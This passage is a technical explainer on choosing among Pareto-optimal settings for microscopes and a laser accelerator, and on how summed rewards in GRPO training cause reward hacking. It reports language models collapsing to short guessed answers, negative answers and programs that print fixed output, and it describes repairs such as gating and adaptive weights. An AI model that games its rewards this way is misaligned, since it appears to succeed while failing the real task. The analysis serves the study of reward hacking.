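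Minimum standards can also lead back to optimising a single metric. Several settings usually pass, and the obvious next step is to choose the one with the highest contrast. On a front, this is the passing setting with the lowest lattice visibility, so the quality of the final image depends almost entirely on the minimum visibility, which the operator may have guessed.

Noise makes this worse. Suppose the minimum lattice visibility is 0.30, and ten high-contrast settings each have a true visibility of 0.25. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, each setting has about a 16% chance of passing, and there is an 82% chance that at least one does. Choosing the highest contrast would favour these settings. Measuring the chosen setting again before using it would reject most of those that passed because of noise.

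### Choosing the sharpest trade-off

An operator who has no limits in mind can look for a *knee*, a point on the front where a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) covers several rules of this kind for cases where nobody has stated a preference. All of them use the shape of the front, but they can select different points.

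One rule, which appears in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025), rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1, draws a straight line between the two extremes, and picks the point furthest from that line, called the knee. Another rule picks the point closest to the *utopia point*, an imaginary solution with the best score on every objective. This distance can be the ordinary straight-line distance or, as *Minimum Manhattan Distance Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Making in Multiobjective Optimization* (2017) proposes, the Manhattan distance, which adds up the shortfalls on each objective.

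The table applies these rules to the undominated settings from the microscope example. After rescaling, setting 2 scores 0.50 for contrast and 0.44 for lattice visibility, and the two extreme settings each score 1 on one objective and 0 on the other.

| Rule | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance from the line between the extremes | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 2 |
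| Smallest straight-line distance to the utopia point | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Smallest Manhattan distance to the utopia point | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1 or 3 |

After rescaling, the Manhattan rule is the same as a weighted sum with equal weights. It therefore chooses an extreme, because a weighted sum cannot select compromises that lie in a dent in the front.

The line rule chooses the compromise for a poor reason. Taken literally, it measures distance on either side of the line, so it treats a dent in the front as a knee. At a real knee the front bulges outwards, and moving away from it gains little on one objective and loses a lot on the other. Setting 2 is in a dent, and moving from there to setting 1 gains 0.50 on the rescaled contrast and loses only 0.44 on lattice visibility.

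Degenerate extremes also affect the choice, even when the rule rejects them. Suppose a search finds the usual two extremes and two good images: P, with a contrast of 0.80 and a lattice visibility of 0.60, and Q, with 0.50 and 0.80. The line rule chooses P. Then the search finds an even brighter blur, with a contrast of 1.60 and a lattice visibility of 0.10. Rescaling now squeezes the other contrast scores closer together, so the rule chooses Q instead.

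*Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) describes rules that use the angle at each point to measure how sharply the front bends there. Because the angle depends only on neighbouring points, a distant extreme point has no effect on it, but a noisy neighbour can change it a lot.

Rules of this kind use no information about what the scores are for. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Framework for Non-linear System Identification* (2019) uses the Manhattan rule and cautions that the rule's choice may not match what the decision maker wants. A knee is a reasonable default when the objectives matter about equally and the front bulges outwards, but a poor one if the sharpest bend falls where no image shows the lattice.

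### Looking at the results themselves

An expert who looks at the images has more information than the scores contain. The blurred image from the gold sample had the best contrast score on the front, but a microscopist could reject it at a glance.

The 2023 study by Pattison and colleagues describes a convenient way to organise the choice. The computer takes small images with a range of astigmatism corrections and arranges them in a grid, called a stigmation tableau, and the user picks the best. The same display would work for a Pareto front, with an image beside each point. If the front is long, a sample spread along it is enough to begin with. The sample should include the ends because, as *Does Preference Always Help?* (2019) notes, the edge solutions help people understand the front's shape and limits.

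*The Power of the Pareto Front* contains a similar comparison for the tapping probe. On the calibration grating, one setting scored best on both agreement between scan lines and closeness to the surface, but the final choice was a different setting with a slightly better phase score and a lower closeness score. Scan lines from three points showed the probe pressing too hard at one, slightly too hard at another, and following the surface well at the third.

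Liu and Kalinin justify the loss of closeness by pointing out that a tilted sample also changes the measured height of the probe, which makes this reward a weaker measure of scan quality. The explanation makes sense, but they offered it after seeing which reward was sacrificed, and people can usually find some reason why it mattered less. A laboratory could justify the choice better by writing down before the search which reward it would give up first.

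Inspection replaces one proxy with another, the expert's impression of the image. An expert who likes clean, bright pictures may favour images with high contrast scores. Experts also can't judge damage too small to see, or whether the image will later help find a better material. Pattison and colleagues list operators' subjective bias and variable data quality among their reasons for automating microscopes. Asking the expert a narrow question, such as whether the rows of atoms can be counted, would probably lead to less bias than asking which picture looks best.

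### Fitting weights to a chosen point

After choosing a point, an operator can turn that choice into weights that combine the objectives into a single score, then run a new search on that score to find something better nearby. *Pareto Optimization of a Laser Wakefield Accelerator* (Irshad, Eberle and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of this on a real machine by the group that ran the accelerator simulations.

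Their laser fired 30-femtosecond pulses into a gas jet 7 millimetres long. A blade in the gas flow created a sudden drop in density, which let electrons into the wave behind the pulse. The search moved the jet and the blade, each in two directions. A magnet spread the electrons by energy, and screens recorded the spectrum.

The researchers first dealt with a measurement problem like the one in their simulations, where the mean energy could be far from the peak. One setting appeared to give a stable beam at 350 MeV, but most of its charge was in a beam whose energy varied between 200 and 350 MeV. They therefore used a statistical model to split each spectrum into bunches of electrons, and scored only the bunch they wanted.

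The first run maximised charge and mean energy and minimised the spread of energies. The search tried 60 positions, with 10 shots at each, and 35 were undominated. Among 60 random points with three unrelated scores, about 12 would be undominated on average, so 35 is a sign of strong conflict between the objectives.

Much of the conflict comes from limited energy. The beam's total energy is its charge multiplied by its mean energy, and most of the undominated beams carried about 4% of the laser's energy. A pulse of about 4 joules therefore gives the beam about 0.16 joules, enough for 500 picocoulombs at 320 MeV or 800 at 200 MeV. The front shows these options, but the choice between them depends on what the beam is for.

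The goal of the second run was a beam at 250 MeV. The objectives were now charge, energy spread, distance from 250 MeV, and instability. With 5 shots at each position, 22 of the 65 positions tested were undominated. The front was smaller than in the first run despite the extra objective, probably because a fixed target energy removed most of the freedom to trade energy for charge.

Instability was the square root of the sum of three squared terms, one for each of the other objectives. Each term was the standard deviation of that objective over the shots, divided by its mean. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that this formula makes stability appear to get worse as the energy spread or the distance from the target gets smaller. For example, a beam that misses the target by 2 MeV on average, with a standard deviation of 2 MeV, gets a distance term of 1, while a beam that misses by 50 MeV with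 the same standard deviation gets 0.04. The formula therefore favours a beam that consistently misses by a wide margin, and such a beam would be on the front if it had the lowest instability of all.

They then chose a point p on the front and fitted weights to it, using the formula

O = a × charge + b × energy spread + c × distance from target,

where a is positive and b and c are negative. They adjusted the weights to minimise

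loss = (highest O on the front) − O(p).

A loss of zero means no other point on the front scores higher than p. An ordinary search on O with these weights reached up to 20 picocoulombs per MeV at the target energy.

This is more informed than choosing weights before the search, because the operator has seen what the weights will favour. But O is a weighted sum, so if p lies in a dent, as setting 2 does in the microscope example, no weights bring the loss to zero. An extreme such as the blurred picture would then score better than p in the new search. The sum of the weights must also stay fixed, since otherwise shrinking them all towards zero would reduce the loss without making p the best choice.

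Even when the loss is zero, p has been compared only with points that the first search found. The new search looks for settings that score better than p on the formula, and one of these could be a degenerate extreme that nobody has seen yet. Irshad and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the new search close to the region they had chosen.

The formula for O also leaves out stability, the fourth objective of the run that produced the front. A setting with more charge and a less stable beam can therefore win the final search. The operator would have seen that loss of stability on the front, but it doesn't affect O. The laboratory could keep the fourth objective's protection by recording the instability at every step and rejecting any setting less stable than p, but it would first need a better formula for instability.

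## What happens when a model is trained on a sum of rewards

A microscope search can store many settings and let an operator choose between them. Training a language model or an image model instead requires a single number for each attempt, which determines whether the model becomes more or less likely to do the same thing again. A developer with several rewards could train a separate model for each trade-off and choose among them afterwards, but every extra model needs a full training run. Most developers therefore combine the rewards for each attempt before the model learns from it, usually by adding them up.

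The *primary reward* is for doing the task, such as solving a maths problem. An *auxiliary reward* is for some other desired property, such as a short answer.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A common training method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao and others introduced in 2024. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes n answers to the same prompt.
2. A program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. If there are several rewards, it combines them here.
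3. The program compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s, where r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers to a prompt are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

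Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that GRPO is based on, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. It compares each attempt with that prediction, so it doesn't need a group.

### Image models that improved with a second reward

The best evidence that extra rewards help comes from image generation. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion using a form of PPO. One reward, GenEval, checks whether an image meets the prompt's requirements, such as the number or colour of objects. A model trained on GenEval alone often drew the right objects but simplified the scene or left out the background. When they added HPS, a score that imitates people's preferences between images, the model still drew the right objects, and the scenes became richer and more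 natural.

Liang and colleagues report that the second reward delayed hacking and made it milder, but did not end it. They advise stopping training early, because shortcuts could still take over if it went on long enough. They also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. This slowed the hacking, but once the reward reached the same level as without the penalty, the images had similar faults.

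Their evidence for this is a set of example images, without any measure of how much hacking occurred. They do give scores for a run that combined GenEval, HPS and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text, with equal weight. After 300 rounds of training, the larger model scored 0.92 on GenEval, compared with 0.20 before training and 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward. HPS rose from 0.175 to 0.313, compared with 0.364 when trained alone. All three scores improved, but each by a little less than when it was the only reward. Because the model was trained to raise these same scores, we can't tell from them whether the pictures got better.

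*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro on HPS, on an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt, and on both together. GPT-4o, as a separate judge, then rated the images on a benchmark not used in training. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Training reward | Realism | Consistency with the prompt | Aesthetics |
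|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.416 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.517 | 0.445 | 0.544 |
| Both | 0.570 | 0.478 | 0.676 |

Either reward alone made the images less realistic than before training, but the two together made them slightly more realistic and gave the best result in every column. On a smaller version with 1 billion parameters, each reward alone raised realism, and the combination raised it most.

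However, some faults remained under every combination, including duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Neither reward penalises these reliably. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a fault. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143.

They then targeted this failure with a third reward, which used a vision-language model to check whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts. This reward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it raised realism on the larger model from 0.570 to 0.647 but lowered aesthetics from 0.676 to 0.588, partly because the colours became less exaggerated. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also targets known hacks, with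 a separate reward for each. One checks for garbled text that nobody requested. Another compares each image with one from the original model, to detect drift towards photographic realism when the prompt specifies a cartoon.

### An easy reward beside a hard one

Li and colleagues found the opposite in language models, where adding a reward often destroyed the skill the model was learning from the primary reward. They explain this with a simple model of the training process in which both rewards are either 0 or 1.

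In this example, correctness is the primary reward and brevity is the auxiliary one. The program can *guess*, which always gives a short answer and is correct with probability η. It can also try to *solve* the problem, which gives an answer that is both correct and short with probability η. Otherwise the answer is long, and is correct with probability ρ. A third option earns nothing. Li and colleagues call η the compatibility of the two rewards and ρ the primary success rate.

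The table works through the case where η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so solving nearly always succeeds.

| | Guess | Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of correct and short | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of short only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Chance of correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Chance of neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average of (correctness + brevity) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Average of the minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.19 | 0.83 |

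Training on the equal sum moves the model towards guessing, because guessing scores higher (0.55 against 0.505). If people actually care about correctness nine times as much as brevity, the last row is the true reward, and training has moved the model from a strategy that scores 0.83 to one that scores 0.19. This happens even though neither reward is wrong, because the sum rewards brevity as much as correctness and the model can always give a short answer.

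Let f(p, a) be the combined reward for primary reward p and auxiliary reward a. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up guessing under the following conditions:

- f is symmetric, so f(1, 0) = f(0, 1), and earning an additional reward never lowers it.
- One reward is worth more than none, so f(0, 0) < f(0, 1) ≤ f(1, 1).
- η and ρ are both below 1.
- Each group has at least two answers, and every strategy starts with some chance of being used.

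The probability of guessing then tends to 1, whatever the starting probabilities. The average reward for guessing exceeds the average for solving by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)),

which is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045.

So a perfect optimiser of the sum would also guess, and the theorem mainly adds that starting with more solving than guessing doesn't prevent this. Li and colleagues calculated a case where the model began by solving 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. Solving became more common at first and the true reward rose, so early checks would have shown steady improvement. Guessing then replaced solving and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

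The takeover can also be slow. With η at 0.8 and ρ at 0.5, it takes about a million updates if the model guesses 1% of the time at the start. A real training run might stop long before that. If ρ is exactly 1, the gap disappears, and whichever of the two strategies is more common at the start wins.

The theorem describes a single prompt and follows the average update, ignoring sampling randomness. It also keeps ρ fixed, whereas a real model gets better at solving problems as it trains, which should narrow the gap. And a takeover by guessing isn't always a hack. If the true reward is 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, guessing is the better strategy when ρ is below about 0.11, because long attempts then fail too often to be worth making.

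### Why the minimum gives a tie

Ranking by the lowest score selected the useful compromise among the microscope settings, but it doesn't help here because each reward is either 0 or 1. The minimum is 1 only when an answer is both correct and short, which happens with probability η under either strategy. A long correct answer gets 0, the same as a short wrong one.

The minimum therefore falls outside the theorem, which requires earning one reward to be worth more than earning none. But it gives solving no advantage. By the argument Li and colleagues use for other ties, the strategy that is more common at the start should win. If η is 0, every answer earns 0 and the model learns nothing.

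### Short answers and negative numbers

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained each on hard maths problems for 500 steps and tested it on 1,498 new ones. The primary reward was 1 if the final answer was correct.

The experiments used two auxiliary rewards. The first rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which a developer might well want. The second rewarded negative final answers, to imitate a flaw in a grading program. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so this second reward almost always conflicts with correctness.

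The table gives pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
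| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |

When brevity was added to the reward, the larger model's answers shrank to about 9 tokens, compared with 310 when only correctness was rewarded. The model had stopped working through the problems and filled in a guessed number. Four attempts did little better than a single attempt, which was already correct 20.7% of the time.

Its pass@4 of 0.220 is well above the untrained model's 0.076. This is probably because answers were cut off at 512 tokens and the untrained model averaged 497, so many of its answers must have ended before reaching a result. A developer who compared only these two numbers would conclude that training had worked, and would miss the loss that the comparison with 0.634 shows.

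Training on the equal sum worked, as measured by that sum. The two rewards averaged about 0.60 for the model that guessed, and would have averaged 0.35 for the model trained on correctness alone.

The negative-number reward did even more damage. Under the equal sum, both models gave negative answers at least 99.9% of the time, and pass@4 fell below that of the untrained models. The minimum worked better on the smaller model than on the larger one, while the weighted sum worked better on the larger model than on the smaller one, so a way of combining rewards that seems safe at one model size may fail at another.

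Li and colleagues estimate the noise in their accuracy figures at about 0.02, far less than these differences. One of the other rules they tried gives exactly the same advantages as the sum when both rewards are 0 or 1, so its runs are close to a repeat of the equal-sum runs. Its accuracy was within 0.01 of the sum's in all four settings.

### Programs that finish at once

The same thing happened when the models wrote programs. The primary reward was for passing every test, and the auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.350 on pass@4 when trained on the equally weighted sum, compared with 0.593 when trained on correctness alone and 0.459 before training. The smaller model scored 0.096 with the sum and 0.325 with correctness alone. Some of the programs printed a fixed answer without reading the input.

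But on the larger model, training on the sum raised the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human-written solution from 16.4% to 20.1%. A user who only wanted fast programs might prefer this model, even though it solved fewer problems.

This benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues lowered the time limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet. Pass@4 was 0.108 for the larger model and zero for the smaller one, and 98% of the smaller model's programs exited within the limit.

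### Why a small weight only delays the collapse

Li and colleagues found that giving the auxiliary reward less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. They trained the smaller model with the negative-number reward at auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Every run ended with nearly all answers negative and an accuracy of 2% to 3% per attempt, compared with 31% when the model was trained on correctness alone.

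Training on the weighted sum led to guessing, even though the sum itself scores guessing lower than training on correctness alone. For the larger model with the brevity reward, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the version trained on correctness alone an average of 0.47, and the version that guessed only 0.28.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes this. Suppose that, on a hard problem, none of the eight answers is correct but two are short. With a weight of 0.1, the short answers earn 0.1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each short answer has an advantage of 1.73. The two correct answers had the same advantage when a correct answer earned 1. The short answers' advantage would still be 1.73 with a weight of 0.001.

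The weight has no effect in such groups. They must have been common early in training, because the untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 8% of the test problems in four attempts.

Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be in their simplified model, assuming that the rewards don't overlap and that training starts from mostly attempting to solve the problem. If attempts succeed 70% of the time, the auxiliary weight can be up to 0.88 times the primary one. This limit falls to 0.52 at a 50% success rate and 0.21 at 30%. At 20% or below, even a thousandth of the primary weight is too much. An optimiser that followed the average reward exactly would be safe at any ratio below the success rate, so below 0.2 when the success rate is 20%. Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for the easy ones may be too large for the hard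 ones.

It is less clear why the same small weight did no harm on the larger model with negative answers. One possibility is that learning to solve problems also shortened the answers, so short ones became common enough to reinforce. Negative answers stayed at about 4% when the model trained on correctness alone.

### What separates the helpful case from the harmful one

None of these studies compares a helpful extra reward with a harmful one under the same conditions. They use different models, training methods and measures of success, so any explanation of why some extra rewards help and others harm is an inference.

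The most likely explanation is that the image rewards penalised each other's shortcuts. An empty background satisfied GenEval but made the picture less attractive, and an attractive picture without the requested objects would have failed GenEval. A single image could also do well on both. The brevity reward, by contrast, introduced a new shortcut without correcting any fault in the correctness reward. A wrong answer of nine tokens earns as much for brevity as a correct answer of 150.

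The studies also differed in how closely a single reward matched the true objective. HPS and GenEval are both rough proxies for a good picture, so training on either one alone did damage that adding the other could reduce. Checking a maths answer against the known solution is much closer to the true objective, so adding a second reward could make the results much worse but only slightly better.

The difficulty of the primary task probably matters too. Stable Diffusion could reach 0.98 on GenEval, while the larger Qwen model solved only about half of its maths problems per attempt, even when trained only on maths. The theorem's gap shrinks as the primary reward becomes more reliable, so a takeover should be slower on an easier task.

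Results from other language models give this some support. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on easier problems, with a brevity limit of 128 tokens. With the equal sum, it learned to reason within the limit instead of guessing, so its accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.77 for correctness alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, collapsed to 9-token answers early in its brevity run, but recovered and finished with an accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.71.

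However, an easier task did not prevent failure when the auxiliary reward conflicted with a correct answer. With the negative-number reward, the same Llama model's pass@4 fell to 0.075, compared with 0.926 when it was trained on correctness alone. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model kept up with the version trained on correctness alone for most of the run, then collapsed to an accuracy of 0.044. The reward for a useless answer therefore seems to matter more than the difficulty of the task. As with the microscope objectives, a developer can check that reward in advance by scoring a few deliberately useless answers.

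## Repairs for training on several rewards

If a useless answer earns one of the rewards, a developer can drop that reward or change how the training program combines it with the others. Researchers have proposed several new ways of combining rewards, and most of the evidence for each comes from the group that proposed it. Other groups have tested some of these methods, with less encouraging results.

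### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO usually adds up the rewards first and then compares each answer's total with the rest of its group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. They compare the answers on each reward separately and then add up the results. With a primary reward p and an auxiliary reward a, the advantage of answer i is

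Aᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄) / sₚ + (aᵢ − ā) / sₐ,

where p̄ and ā are the group's mean rewards, and sₚ and sₐ are the standard deviations. GDPO then rescales these totals across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

If one reward for a translation runs from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, their sum mostly follows the first. Dividing each reward by its own spread removes this problem, and Ichihara and colleagues show that every reward then contributes evenly to training. They report that MO-GRPO outperformed GRPO at translating English into Japanese and Chinese, at following instructions, and on a simple problem of choosing between options with unknown payoffs.

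Liu and colleagues are more concerned about lost information. Suppose the model writes two answers and the first earns nothing. If the second earns one of two rewards, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −1 and 1. If the second earns both rewards, GRPO still gives −1 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Normalising separately gives −2 and 2 in that case, so the model learns more from the better answer. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, which makes all these numbers smaller by the same factor.)

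Liu and colleagues claim a similar benefit for groups where every answer earns exactly one reward, such as two answers that are correct but long and one that is short but wrong. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and so does GDPO with equal weights, although Liu and colleagues write that it would not. Under GDPO, each correct answer gets 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for brevity, and the short one gets −1.41 and 1.41, so every total is zero and neither method favours the correct answers.

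In the GDPO paper's own experiments, GDPO beat GRPO on all three tasks. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to call software tools, with five runs per method, GDPO scored higher on both correctness and format. On maths problems with a length limit, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. Accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, was up to 6.3% higher with GDPO on one model and up to 2.3% higher on another.

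An outside test was less favourable to GDPO. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on maths with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% with GRPO and 52.5% with GDPO, so normalising the rewards separately avoided most of the loss.

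Li and colleagues found no benefit from MO-GRPO in their brevity test. Qwen3-4B scored 0.217 on pass@4, about the same as with a plain sum of the rewards and far below the 0.634 from training on correctness alone. With the reward for negative answers, it scored 0.021. They did not test GDPO, which differs from MO-GRPO by also rescaling across the batch.

MO-GRPO probably failed here because normalisation gives more credit for whichever reward is rarer. Suppose two of eight answers are correct but long, one is short but wrong, and the other five get neither reward. The short answer gets an advantage of 2.07, while each correct answer gets 1.35. The method doesn't account for which reward matters more, so a shortcut gets the most credit while it is still rare.

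The two tests also differed in how easily an answer could earn every reward. Yuan and colleagues gave the full length reward to any answer of up to 2,800 tokens, so most correct answers could earn it. Li and colleagues set the limit at 200 tokens, and even the version of Qwen3-4B trained on correctness alone gave a short correct answer only 12% of the time. In their simplified analysis, when long attempts succeed 90% of the time, MO-GRPO can keep a model solving problems if the probability of earning both rewards is above 0.18. Below that, guessing takes over, somewhat faster than under GRPO. When long attempts succeed 75% of the time or less, guessing could take over at every probability they tried, up to 0.6.

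GDPO fixes one fault of weighted sums by applying the weights after normalising. In a group of eight with no correct answers and two short ones, a weight of 0.1 on brevity has no effect under GRPO, but under GDPO it cuts the short answers' advantage from 1.73 to 0.17 before the rescaling across the batch. If almost no group in the batch contains a correct answer, though, the rescaling makes that advantage large again. Liu and colleagues found that a model may still pursue a much easier reward even when the developer gives that reward a low weight.

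### Constraints on the auxiliary reward

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can choose how often the model should earn the auxiliary reward and let the program adjust the weight to reach that level. Li and colleagues adapted this idea from a 2024 paper by Moskovitz and others, *Confronting reward model overoptimization with constrained RLHF*. Their version trains on p + νa, where the weight ν starts at 0.5 and changes after every batch:

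new ν = max(0, ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − average auxiliary reward)).

In the brevity test, this method raises the weight when fewer than half the answers are short and lowers it when more than half are. If every answer is short, the weight falls by 0.025 a step and reaches zero after 20 steps, after which the program trains on correctness alone.

Even with this repair, Qwen3-4B scored only 0.222 on pass@4, and its answers averaged 9 tokens. The brevity reward's weight probably reached zero too late. Once the model writes only guesses, its groups contain no worked solutions for the correctness reward to reinforce. It can learn to guess better, but removing the brevity reward doesn't bring the longer answers back.

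The reward for negative answers was an unfair test of constraints because its target required at least half the answers to be negative. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so any model that met the target would get at least 45% wrong. Before training, a developer should check that good answers can meet the target.

These results apply to the adaptation and are only weak evidence of how the original method would perform. The adaptation also did much better on two Llama models with a brevity reward. Their accuracy stayed above 0.6, compared with 0.766 when only correctness was rewarded. Li and colleagues did not try the reverse arrangement, which would require a minimum accuracy and then reward brevity.

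One attempted repair added a KL penalty to the plain sum of the rewards, to restrict how far the model could move from its original behaviour. With a small penalty, Qwen3-4B collapsed as before, to an accuracy of 0.203 per attempt. With a penalty 100 times larger, it hardly learned anything, and its accuracy rose only from 0.049 to 0.054.

### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues adjust all the weights according to how each reward is progressing. They developed the method after training with fixed, equal weights went wrong within a few steps. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the rewards for format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, so the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973. The model had switched to short, correctly formatted but wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards.

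Their program keeps a running average μ of each reward, its standard deviation σ, and the latest change in the average, Δ. From these it calculates three signals:

- shortfall: S = softplus(5 × (μ̄ − μ)), where μ̄ is the mean of the averages for all the rewards
- volatility: V = 1 + σ / μ
- lack of progress: P = softplus(−5 × Δ)

The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), turns any number into a positive one. (The full formula for V adds a tiny constant to μ to avoid dividing by zero.) The program multiplies the signals to get U = S × V × P and sets the weight of each reward to

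w = K × U / (sum of U over all rewards),

where K is the number of rewards, so the average weight is always 1.

For example, suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.2, format and length both average 0.9, and these averages are steady. Accuracy gets a shortfall of 2.43 and a volatility of 3, while format and length each get 0.27 and 1.33. The resulting weights are about 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 for each of the others. With these weights, a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements earns 0.27, while a correct answer that fails both earns 2.73. With equal weights, the wrong answer would earn 2 and the correct one 1.

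The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of maths problems. DRBO is an earlier method that adjusts weights based on a single signal, either low scores or recent improvement.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
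| DRBO, favouring recent improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Three signals | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The model with fixed weights has a higher average over all the criteria than the model trained with the three signals (75.4 against 66.8), but it is much worse at maths. Choosing between trained models by average score would therefore mean picking the worse solver. The model with the highest average in the table is less accurate than the untrained one. The most accurate model loses marks on format and length mainly because harder problems need longer reasoning, which can reach the 3,000-token limit before the answer is complete.

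The gain over the untrained model is less certain than the gain over fixed weights. Yuan and colleagues report single runs, and their main result is the best of the 12 combinations of settings they tried. Average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% across the 12. All 12 did far better than fixed weights, but two did worse than the untrained model. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the two harder sets of problems, one of which, from AIME, has only 30 different problems.

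Yuan and colleagues also describe adaptive weights as complementary to GDPO. Adding them raised GDPO's accuracy from 52.5% to 57.2%, but adaptive weights with ordinary GRPO reached 60.7%. On this evidence, a developer who already uses adaptive weights gains nothing by also normalising each reward, as GDPO does.

The method also worked when the model was rewarded for correct answers and for citing sources. With fixed weights, a model could earn the citation reward by writing fluently about a relevant document without answering the question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average of the correctness and citation scores rose from 59.2 with fixed weights to 75.6 with adaptive ones. The gain was only about half a point when the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

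Adaptive weighting gives more weight to rewards that lag. This makes sense for accuracy but not for the reward for negative answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B earned that reward about 0.5% of the time and the correctness reward about 5% of the time. With those averages, the formula would give negative answers nearly three times as much weight as correctness. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether the rewards are valid.

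### Gating the auxiliary reward

Gating removes the payment for a short wrong answer altogether. Li and colleagues use the formula

R = p × (1 + λa) / (1 + λ),

where λ is the gate weight and controls how much the auxiliary reward adds. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1.

In the earlier example, guessing earned a higher average reward than solving under the equal sum. Under gating, a guess earns a reward only when it is correct, which is 10% of the time, so guessing averages 0.10. Solving gives a short correct answer 10% of the time and a long correct one 81% of the time, so it averages 0.10 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505.

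Gating also fixes the problem that made small weights useless. If none of eight answers is correct and two are short, all eight earn 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. In any other group, a short wrong answer earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. Li and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, training then leads to solving from any starting point and with any positive λ. The proof requires that long attempts sometimes succeed and that the two rewards don't always coincide.

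The table compares gating with the other repairs that Li and colleagues tested, using pass@4 on maths problems.

| Method | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Constraint (adapted) | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

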